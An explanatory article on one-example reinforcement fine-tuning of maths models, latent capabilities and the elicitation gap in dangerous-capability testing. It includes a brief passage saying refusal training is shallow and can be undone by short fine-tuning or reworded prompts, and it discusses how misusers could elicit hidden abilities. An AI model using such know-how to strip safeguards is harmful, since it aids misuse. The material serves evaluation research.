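# Few-example reinforcement fine-tuning, latent capabilities and the elicitation gap

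## What it means for a model to have an ability it does not show

Few-example reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model on very few problems, from one to a few dozen. The model attempts each problem many thousands of times, a program marks the answers right or wrong, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a single maths problem as the whole training set. This raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a standard test of 500 competition-style problems.

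One problem contains very little mathematics, so it is hard to see how the model could have learned from it to solve almost 190 more of the 500. Perhaps the model could already solve them, and training only made it do so more reliably. Perhaps the thousands of attempts taught it something general about working through a problem. Many of the original failures may also have had little to do with mathematics, since a marking program gives no credit for a sound solution that breaks off before stating its answer in the expected form. These explanations can all be partly true.

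Which of them is right matters well beyond maths, because developers and governments test models for abilities they hope not to find, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge of weapons development. A low score is reassuring if the model lacks the ability, but much less so if a small amount of training would bring it out.

### How a model acquires its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections between the network's processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting the weights whenever the model makes mistakes.

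Most of a model's training is pretraining. The model receives an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a maths question, a base model may answer it, write a second question, or answer correctly and ramble on. Pretraining rewards likely continuations, which are often not the best ones the model could produce.

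Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of good responses and train the model to imitate them. This works much like pretraining but uses far less text, chosen for the purpose. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of teaching a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions by training it on responses that refuse them.

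Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, so it needs no worked solutions. The model writes several complete attempts at each problem, called rollouts. Wang and colleagues sampled eight at a time. The program gives a rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then changes the weights to make the tokens of better-than-average rollouts more probable and those of worse ones less probable. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct rollouts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below (the algorithm then rescales these differences). If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, so RLVR depends on a model that already succeeds sometimes.

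According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements in AI came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

### Capability, elicitation and teaching

We ordinarily say that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts this idea to language models. On its account, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task when it "tries". The conditions include how the prompt is worded and how answers are sampled. A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

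The definition requires reliability in order to rule out luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It would eventually produce any given proof or poem, but nobody would credit it with the ability to write them. The condition about trying rules out another kind of accident. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding. Changing the input can reveal this. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The same kind of check can catch memorised test answers, because they do not carry over to new questions.

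On this account, a failure is much weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a success. A person who can recognise a forged vase may miss one in bad light, and a model may fail at a task it can do because of the prompt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, wrote worse code when the prompt contained examples with subtle bugs than when the examples were clean. The gap was wider in larger models. The test format can also hide abilities. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of the same skills, including analogical reasoning and judgements of grammar, and found that models scored lower on the more demanding tests. The difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less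 training data, which matters here because most experiments on few-example training use small models.

A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show by default but that a small intervention brings out. Elicitation means bringing out an ability the model already has, by prompting, tools, repeated sampling or training. Teaching is training that gives the model an ability it lacked. Since training can either elicit an ability or teach one, we cannot tell which happened from the name of the technique.

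Refusals are the easiest case to classify. A chatbot that declines to write hate speech can usually still write it. Harding and Sharadin argue that the post-training that makes it refuse changes how often the model tries, but has little effect on what happens when it does. Their evidence is that this training changes the weights only slightly, that a short round of further fine-tuning undoes it, and that suitably worded prompts get around it.

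Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it can perform the task with prompting, with fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, or with some other technique that draws on latent abilities "rather than adding new capabilities". This definition doesn't settle harder cases, where the dispute is over whether the technique added anything new. The amount of data doesn't settle them either, because even a small dataset can teach a model something new, such as a fact it has never seen. Harding and Sharadin are more careful. They treat a model before and after fine-tuning as two different models, and regard success after fine-tuning that takes few resources as indirect evidence that the original had the ability. They also hold that tuning a model differs from training one only in degree.

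It seems best to treat elicitation and teaching as two ends of a scale, with many real cases in between. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) and the related *Bits That Count* try to quantify that scale by measuring how much generalizable information a model absorbs in training. Donoway and colleagues also explain that ordinary scores are not enough, because a model with a latent ability and a model with none can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data.

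### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation records and the score the model could reach with a stated amount of further elicitation. The gap is zero if no further effort is made. With unlimited data and computing power, developers could train almost any model to do almost anything its architecture allows, so the gap would not be evidence about the model they started with. Any figure between these extremes is meaningful only when reported with a budget that covers data, computing power and the skill of the people doing the work.

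Elicitation can improve performance a lot even when it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, by up to 20 times using techniques such as tools and step-by-step reasoning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, refers to findings by the evaluation organisation METR that, on certain tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions. The audit concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about one testing configuration.

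For safety tests, the natural level of elicitation effort is what the people one is worried about could manage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines elicitation by the enhancement "a motivated bad actor would carry out" through fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is similar. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, and lists fine-tuning among the possible measures. Such rules leave a great deal to judgement. For example, a company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also ties the effort to the resources of the relevant threat actors, but the reviewers complain that it does not specify those resources or how much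 computing power goes into fine-tuning.

### Rare successes and pass@k

Some abilities are hidden simply because they appear rarely. Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. The usual measure of this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

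pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 23% |

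Real models show such a spread. On three of the example problems in Chen and colleagues' paper, one version of Codex had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Across their test of 164 programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem.

In practice nobody knows p. The obvious shortcut is to estimate it from the samples and put the estimate into the formula, but the result comes out too low on average, because the formula is curved: overestimates of p raise the answer by less than underestimates lower it. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing more samples than they need. They draw n answers (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and ask how often a random selection of k from the n would contain no correct answer. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong ones. The estimate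 for one problem is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. The correction is not trivial. For a true success rate of 1%, the real pass@100 is about 63%. With 200 samples the shortcut gives 55% on average, while this estimator averages the correct 63%.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 problems, with one attempt at each. Model A has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Model B always solves one particular problem and never solves the others. Both have an expected score of 1%, but with 256 attempts per problem, A would solve about 92 of the 100 at least once, and B would still solve one. On a single run, A would also score zero more than a third of the time, as a model with no ability would. One score is therefore not enough to tell these models apart. Repeated sampling helps, but it cannot prove that an ability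 is absent. Even 200 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. In RLVR, where a model may make thousands of attempts at a problem, that rate would produce plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

A high pass@k can be weak evidence of ability because some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. On a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, blind guessing gets a given problem right within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k also assumes an oracle that picks out the correct answer. A more heavily trained version of Codex wrote at least one correct program in 100 tries for 77.5% of the problems. The figure fell to 44.5% when the researchers chose one program per problem without running the tests, taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. Since most samples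 are wrong when an ability is rare, the ability is useful mainly to someone who can check answers easily, for example by running the code.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help with harmful work, such as carrying out a cyberattack or developing a weapon, or do that work itself. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the developer starts from a capability threshold, a level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm. Letting an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help would be too dangerous, so evaluators use proxy tasks, such as multiple-choice questions on how to synthesise a pathogen. Other evaluations give the model practical tasks to complete as an agent, have experts grade its free-form answers, or measure how much better people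 do a difficult job with its help.

If the model does badly on a test, the developer can use the result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case based on what the model cannot do is called an inability case. Its appeal is that a model that cannot help a terrorist needs no filters or monitoring to stop it from helping. But inability is much harder to establish by testing than ability. A few clean successes are enough to show that a model can do something, whereas an inability case requires that the model not succeed under any conditions that a likely misuser could arrange.

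A model's measured score is a lower bound on what it can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) explains that a developer's evaluation is limited by the developer's own prompts, software and fine-tuning budget, so an outsider with better tools or more computing power may exceed the result. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation by the opposite aim, as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how a model will score on some measure of risk. The two descriptions are compatible, but a measured score can serve as an upper bound only if the evaluators got at least as much out of the model as any likely adversary will. For human misusers, Redwood Research suggests comparing labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try the same thing, though not the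 whole community of people who work on open models.

Evaluators often cannot defend that premise with confidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

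How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the missing ability is closer to latent or absent. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability with very little data and computing power, while teaching a model a new ability presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B doubled its score after training on one maths problem with an automatic marker. This is a reason to look for gains from small amounts of training in the models that developers test for dangerous abilities. It doesn't show how large those gains would be, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a very small model and maths answers are easy to check.

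## How reinforcement learning on a single example works

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how small the RLVR training set could be before performance suffered. They drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 competition-style maths problems with answers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on all of them for 500 steps. On each pass through the set, they recorded how often the model solved each problem. They then ranked the problems from highest to lowest variance in success rate across passes, which put problems the model always or never solved last. They reasoned that reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward, so a problem whose rewards changed during training should be more useful.

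In the top-ranked problem, the wind pressure P on a sail is proportional to the sail's area A and the cube of the wind speed V, so P = kAV³, where k is a constant. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet of sail, and the problem is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The figures for the 8 mph wind give k = 1/256, so V³ = 2048 and V is about 12.70. The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

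The base model could almost solve this problem before any training. It usually got as far as the cube root of 2048 but gave varying values for it. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% ended in 12.7 (or 12.70) and only 6.3% in 12.8, the answer key's slightly incorrect value. The error did little harm. When the researchers corrected the key to 12.7 and trained again, the best MATH500 score was 73.4%, compared with 74.8% with the original key.

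### One problem, two million answers

The training software works through problems in batches of 128, so the researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the same problem. At every step, the model wrote 8 answers to each copy, and the software updated the weights eight times using these 1,024 rollouts. A run lasted up to 2,000 steps, or about 2 million answers to the same problem. Runs on the full set of 1,209 problems had the same batch size and maximum length, so each problem received only about 1,700 answers.

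One-example RLVR needs very little data, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it saves no computation and may need more than ordinary RLVR. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports that one-example reinforcement learning took over 120 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to score about 75% on MATH500. The paper's own method reached that level after 5 GPU hours of training. However, it trains the model to imitate 600 critiques of solutions to a single problem, and stronger proprietary models wrote those critiques, so the model receives far more outside information than a right-or-wrong mark contains.

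### From marks to weight changes

Wang and colleagues mainly used an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization ("policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for the system being trained). For each rollout, GRPO turns the comparison with the group's average into a number called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_8)) / std(r_1, …, r_8).

Here r_i is the reward of answer i (1 or 0), and std is the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If a fraction p of the answers are right, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). For example, with 5 of 8 right, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each right answer gets 0.375/0.484 = +0.77 and each wrong one gets −0.625/0.484 = −1.29.

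| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | no signal |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | no signal | – |

The rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage, so a lone success among failures, or a lone mistake among successes, changes the weights a lot. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the division makes the advantages almost three times as large in a group of eight with a single odd one out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains how two later algorithms change this part of GRPO. Dr. GRPO drops the division, and DAPO skips groups in which every answer gets the same mark, because they contain no contrast between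 right and wrong.

If the marking program for the wind problem accepts only 12.8 and the model gives that answer 6.3% of the time, about 40% of groups will contain at least one success. Around 50 of the 128 copies would then provide a training signal at the first step, and most of those would have a single right answer with an advantage of +2.65. The model's accuracy on the problem came close to 100% before step 100. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found similarly fast learning in one-example training on logic puzzles. Accuracy on the training puzzle became high within a few dozen steps, even when the model initially solved that puzzle much less often than an easy one.

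GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, so a mistake that the model later corrects gets the same reinforcement as the correction.

Because the software makes eight updates from one batch of answers, the model gradually moves away from the version that wrote them. GRPO limits this movement. If ρ is the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, GRPO maximises

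min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2. Once a token in a right answer has become 20% more probable, making it more probable still brings no further benefit on that batch. For a token in a wrong answer, the pressure stops once it has become 20% less probable.

The policy loss is this objective with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. Wang and colleagues' software adds two small terms to it. One penalises the model for moving away from the original model's way of writing, measured by the KL divergence. The other favours higher entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so that the model keeps producing varied answers. Both coefficients have a magnitude of 0.001. The software also applies weight decay, a common technique that pulls all the weights slightly towards zero.

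### Results with one, two and thousands of problems

The researchers tested the models on six sets of problems: MATH500, three sets from American school competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), OlympiadBench, and Minerva Math, which contains undergraduate science and maths problems. Training on the wind problem raised the average score from 17.6% to 35.0%. The paper's headline figures, 73.6% on MATH500 and an average of 35.7%, come from training on another problem, which ranked thirteenth by variance. It asks for the equation of a circle through three given points, and then the slope parameter of a line that cuts the circle in a chord of length 4. The base model solved it in 21.9% of 128 attempts.

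| Training problems | Average on six tests | Step with the best average |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17.6% | – |
| Wind problem | 35.0% | 1,540 |
| Circle problem | 35.7% | 2,000 |
| Wind and circle problems | 36.6% | 1,980 |
| 1,209 problems from DeepScaleR | 35.9% | 1,560 |
| 7,500 problems from the MATH training set | 36.7% | 2,000 |

The differences between the trained models are too small to mean much. Wang and colleagues report that storing the untrained model's weights at a different numerical precision moved its average from 17.6% to 19.6%. The table is good evidence that training this model on one problem can work about as well as training it on thousands, but it does little to show that two problems work better than 1,209.

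Even low-ranked problems can work well. The researchers trained on 14 problems individually, from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Twelve of them raised the MATH500 score by between 28 and 38 points, including two from near the bottom. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, because one had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard. Training on them still raised the score by 18 and 9 points, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on the model's answers being marked correct. The ranking may help a little when training uses several problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model from the same family, averaged 42.5% after training on the 16 top-ranked problems and 40.2% after training on 16 random ones.

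The gains also spread well beyond the topic of the training problem. The wind problem counts as algebra, and training on it raised the best MATH500 run's algebra score from 37.1% to 88.7%. The run's score also rose from 24.2% to 79.0% in number theory and from 39.0% to 56.1% in geometry, and it improved in the other four topics. Training on a problem from the same topic brought no clear advantage. Training on one number theory problem led to a number theory score of 66.1%, while training on a precalculus problem led to 82.3%. If the model were mainly learning the mathematics in the training problem, the number theory problem should have led to the higher score.

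The effect was much smaller outside maths. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, with an easier and a harder part. Training on the circle problem raised the score on the easier part from 48.0% to 55.8%, and on the harder part from 30.2% to 33.4%. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options. Training on the 1,209 maths problems lowered the score on the easier part to 42.2%.

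The result also holds for a larger model and another algorithm. Training on the wind problem alone raised the six-test average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.4% to 40.2%, compared with 42.8% for all 1,209 problems. Training on four problems raised it to 42.5%. PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. The small model trained with PPO averaged 33.8% with the wind problem and 35.4% with the full set. Llama, instruction-tuned and distilled models gained less, and some were less stable in training.

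### Rising scores after the problem is solved

The model had nearly mastered the wind problem and the circle problem before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. With the wind problem, the six-test average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, more than half the total gain. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement post-saturation generalization.

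Almost nine-tenths of the wind problem's effect on MATH500 came much earlier, in the first 60 steps. The score rose from 36.0% to 53.8% by step 20 and to 69.8% by step 60, after about 61,000 rollouts. It was 70.4% at step 500, 72.2% at step 1,300 and 74.0% at step 1,860. The 1,800 steps after step 60 added 21 more solved problems out of 500.

With larger training sets, test scores level off before training accuracy does. When Wang and colleagues trained on 1,209 problems, accuracy on the training problems had not levelled off after 2,000 steps, but test scores barely improved after step 1,000. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a similar run, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through the MATH training set. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its MATH500 score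 stayed at around 72%.

A model can keep learning from a problem it has already solved, even though GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every answer is right. Wang and colleagues attribute this to accuracy never quite reaching 100%. The entropy term keeps the answers varied, and some variations lead to mistakes. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of groups contain at least one mistake, or about ten of the 128 groups at each step. Even at 99.9%, there is about one such group per step. A lone mistake in a group has an advantage of −2.65, so these rare failures still have a large effect. The researchers also measured the policy gradient, the change in the weights due to the policy loss, and found that it did not vanish after step 100.

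This explains why training continues to change the model, but not why the changes help on other problems. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the training problem works as a check on exploration. The entropy term moves the model towards new ways of writing out a solution, and the marks penalise those that lead to a wrong answer. The model would then keep a wider range of working methods, some of which help on other problems. They have some evidence for the role of exploration, but the rest of the conjecture is untested. Without the entropy term, scores improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling the training answers more randomly added another 0.8.

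*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) supports one part of this explanation, that solved problems become useful again when there are mistakes to learn from. Its method puts wrong answers back into the groups for problems the model already solves. Over 80 steps of this training, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22.1% to 32.7%. The training used hundreds of problems, though, so it gives little evidence on whether a single solved problem can provide enough variety.

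In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found much less improvement after saturation, which they defined as the first step at which the training reward reached 99% of its maximum. They trained several models with GRPO on eight problems picked at random from a range of difficulties. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302, by which time it had gained 29.7 points on MATH500. Its best later score was only 1.5 points higher. A run with 2,048 problems was no further ahead at step 302, and its average score on the two main maths tests was slightly lower.

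The training objective Rahman and colleagues report has no entropy term, which may be why they saw so little late improvement. That would fit with what Wang and colleagues saw when they removed their entropy term. Still, both the eight-problem run and the wind problem's MATH500 scores suggest that most of the useful learning usually happens while the model is still improving on its training problems. The circle problem is the main evidence that late gains can be large.

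### Gibberish on the training problem

At around step 1,300 the model began to write longer and more varied solutions to the wind problem. By step 1,860 it was mixing the correct calculation with meaningless fragments of code and several languages. The loss helps explain this. The marking program checks only the final answer, so nonsense around a correct calculation doesn't reduce the reward, and unpredictable text increases entropy. The penalty for departing from the original model's way of writing is small.

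The model's answers to test problems remained readable. One MATH500 problem asks for the roots of (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³. Before training, the model repeated the word "Highlight" and gave no answer. At step 1,860 it wrote an ordinary solution, looking for rational roots among the factors of the constant term. From about step 1,250, the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" became more common in its test answers. Wang and colleagues regard the gibberish as overfitting, meaning the model has adapted too closely to its training data, but they have no firm explanation of why it doesn't harm the test answers.

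Higher entropy can be harmful. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that, in training on few examples, simply rewarding entropy often makes it grow out of control. The model then writes disordered text and does badly on many tests. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained with the entropy term alone. Test scores rose for the first few steps and then quickly fell to zero.

### Which part of the training does the work

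Improvement long after a model has mastered its training data resembles grokking, which researchers have observed in small neural networks. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones, and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to do well on new ones too. Grokking depends strongly on weight decay and similar techniques. To test whether one-example training works the same way, Wang and colleagues trained on the wind problem with different parts of the loss switched on.

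| Active parts of the training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Weight decay and KL term | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Policy loss | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Policy loss and weight decay | 71.4% | 16.3% |
| Policy loss, weight decay and KL term | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Policy loss and entropy term | 75.6% | 17.1% |
| All four | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Entropy term | 63.4% | 8.8% |

The policy loss accounts for most of the improvement by itself. Adding weight decay makes no visible difference, and weight decay and the KL term don't help without the policy loss. This is strong evidence against grokking as the explanation. The timing doesn't fit either. In grokking, the test score stays low long after the network has learned its training data, but here most of the rise on MATH500 came in the first 60 steps.

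The last row is odd because training with the entropy term alone involves no grading of the model's answers, yet twenty steps of it raised the MATH500 score to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the gain comes mostly from format correction, which they investigated separately with rewards for format alone, wrong answer keys and worked examples in the prompt.

### How the choice of checkpoint affects the scores

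The researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 20 steps, or 100 times in a full run. For their main results, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on the six tests. For the results by topic and the comparison of loss terms, they chose the best checkpoint for each test separately. Choosing checkpoints with a separate set of problems is more careful, as Wang, Nie and colleagues did with 500 other MATH problems.

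Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score overstates every trained model's performance, because that checkpoint's score probably benefited from luck. Suppose that 100 checkpoints were equally good and that chance moved each score independently, with a standard deviation of one point. The best score would then be about 2.5 points too high on average. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the true effect is probably smaller for the same amount of noise. It can't explain a rise of 18 points in the average, and it affects the runs with one problem and with 1,209 in much the same way. But it could explain part of the wind problem's 3.4-point rise after step 100, because that rise is measured up to step 1,540, the checkpoint with the best average. Selection also partly explains why the headline result uses the circle problem, which had the best average among the single problems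 whose averages the paper lists.

The starting score is uncertain too. Wang, Nie and colleagues cite a standardised re-test in which the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 51.7% on MATH500 and averaged 25.0% on the six tests. Wang and colleagues measured 36.0% on MATH500. Starting from 51.7%, a final score of 73.6% would be a gain of about 22 points instead of 38, although the trained model might also have scored differently under the re-test's conditions.

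## What the gain from one example consists of

The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box, so that the marking program can find it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B boxed an answer to only 60% of the problems. Training on the wind problem may therefore have taught the model little more than to finish its responses. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the model on the same problem with a reward for format alone. A response earned 1 if the program could extract a final answer from it, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise.

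| Test | Untrained | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of the rise that the format reward also produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0% | 65.4% | 72.8% | 80% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% | 43.8% | 51.6% | 67% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 65% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 83% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 24% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 3.8% | 7.1% | none |
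| Average | 17.6% | 29.2% | 35.0% | 67% |

Training without rewarding correctness therefore achieved about four fifths of the rise on MATH500 and two thirds of the average rise. The low shares on the two AIME tests are less reliable because each test has only 30 problems. On AIME 2024, the gap between the two rewards is two problems.

Most of the gain from ordinary RLVR on this model doesn't depend on the answer key either. Training on all 1,209 problems brought the model to 65.0% on MATH500 with the format reward, compared with 73.6% with the correctness reward. This partly explains why training on one problem can nearly match training on all 1,209.

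### Answers that never arrive

Wang and colleagues found that about 40% of the untrained model's MATH500 answers ended in repetition. One answer consisted of the word "Highlight" over and over. The figure was about 20% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

A model could also lose marks by finding the right answer and failing to box it. The researchers checked for this by having a larger model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each MATH500 answer contained the correct result anywhere, boxed or not. It found a correct result in 35.8% of the untrained model's answers, compared with an official score of 36.0%. At step 1,860 of training, it found one in 74.6%, compared with an official score of 74.0%. So the marking program missed hardly any of the untrained model's correct results, and training made the model reach correct results that it had not been reaching.

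The model may still have learned to finish more problems without getting better at mathematics. If all the untrained model's correct answers were boxed, about 60% of its boxed answers were correct. Had it finished the other problems and done equally well on them, it would have scored about 60% overall, which would account for 24 points of the 38-point rise by step 1,860. This rough estimate is probably too high, since the model may have got stuck more often on harder problems.

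Some of the improvement comes from more than finishing more answers. At step 60, the model boxed 97% of its answers, and about 72% of the boxed ones were correct. At step 1,860, it boxed 94%, but about 79% of those were correct.

How much a run adds to the format gain depends on the training problem. Of the twelve single problems that raised the MATH500 score by 28 points or more, four brought the model to between 64.0% and 65.6%, no better than the format reward did. The researchers also tried a shortened wind problem that asks only for the cube root of 2048, the one step the model tended to get wrong. Training on it brought the model to 65.4% on MATH500 and 30.0% on average, 5 points below the average for the full problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that the full problem works better because its several steps give the model more room to try different ways of reasoning.

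### Training without a useful answer key

Training with the entropy term alone took the model to 63.4% on MATH500 in twenty steps, almost as high as with the format reward. It also raised the six-test average to 25.0%. One plausible reason is that a model caught in a loop gives nearly all its probability to the next repetition, and higher entropy makes it more likely to stop repeating. But this can't be the only reason, because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 7 points from ten steps of the same training, although it rarely repeated itself before.

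Wang and colleagues also trained the model on the wind problem with wrong answer keys. When the key was 929725, which the model never guessed, none of its answers were marked correct, and its best MATH500 score was 64.4%. When the key was 4, which it sometimes guessed, it learned to give that answer to the wind problem every time and scored 57.0% on MATH500. That is 21 points above the untrained score but lower than the score with the key it never guessed. Rewarding a wrong answer presumably reinforces the bad reasoning that leads to it.

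Larger training sets tolerate many errors. When the researchers replaced the answers to 60% of the 1,209 problems with random wrong ones, the model still reached 71.8% on MATH500. With 90% wrong, it reached 67.8%, which is lower than its score after training on the wind problem alone, even though about 120 answers were correct.

### Random rewards

The most extreme version of this experiment removes all information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on problems from DeepScaleR, using several substitutes for the correct answer key. In one run, every answer had a 50% chance of a reward, regardless of content. In another, the model was rewarded only for matching answers known to be wrong. In a third, it was rewarded for matching its own most common answer out of 64 before this training. The table shows the gains on MATH500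 from a starting score of 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answer, one training problem | 26.0 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters as much gain as correct rewards. They worked more slowly on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which began to improve only after about 100 steps.

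Other model families responded very differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained 15.5 points from correct rewards and nothing substantial from the other rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about 7 points from informative rewards and lost points from uninformative ones. Shao and colleagues also repeated one-example training on ten models and found that it worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others.

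"Spurious Rewards" traces much of the difference to what it calls code reasoning. Before reinforcement training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers and predicted the output, since it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training raised the share with code to about 90% or more, even when the rewards were random. On average across the different rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code, compared with 79% for the 1.5B model.

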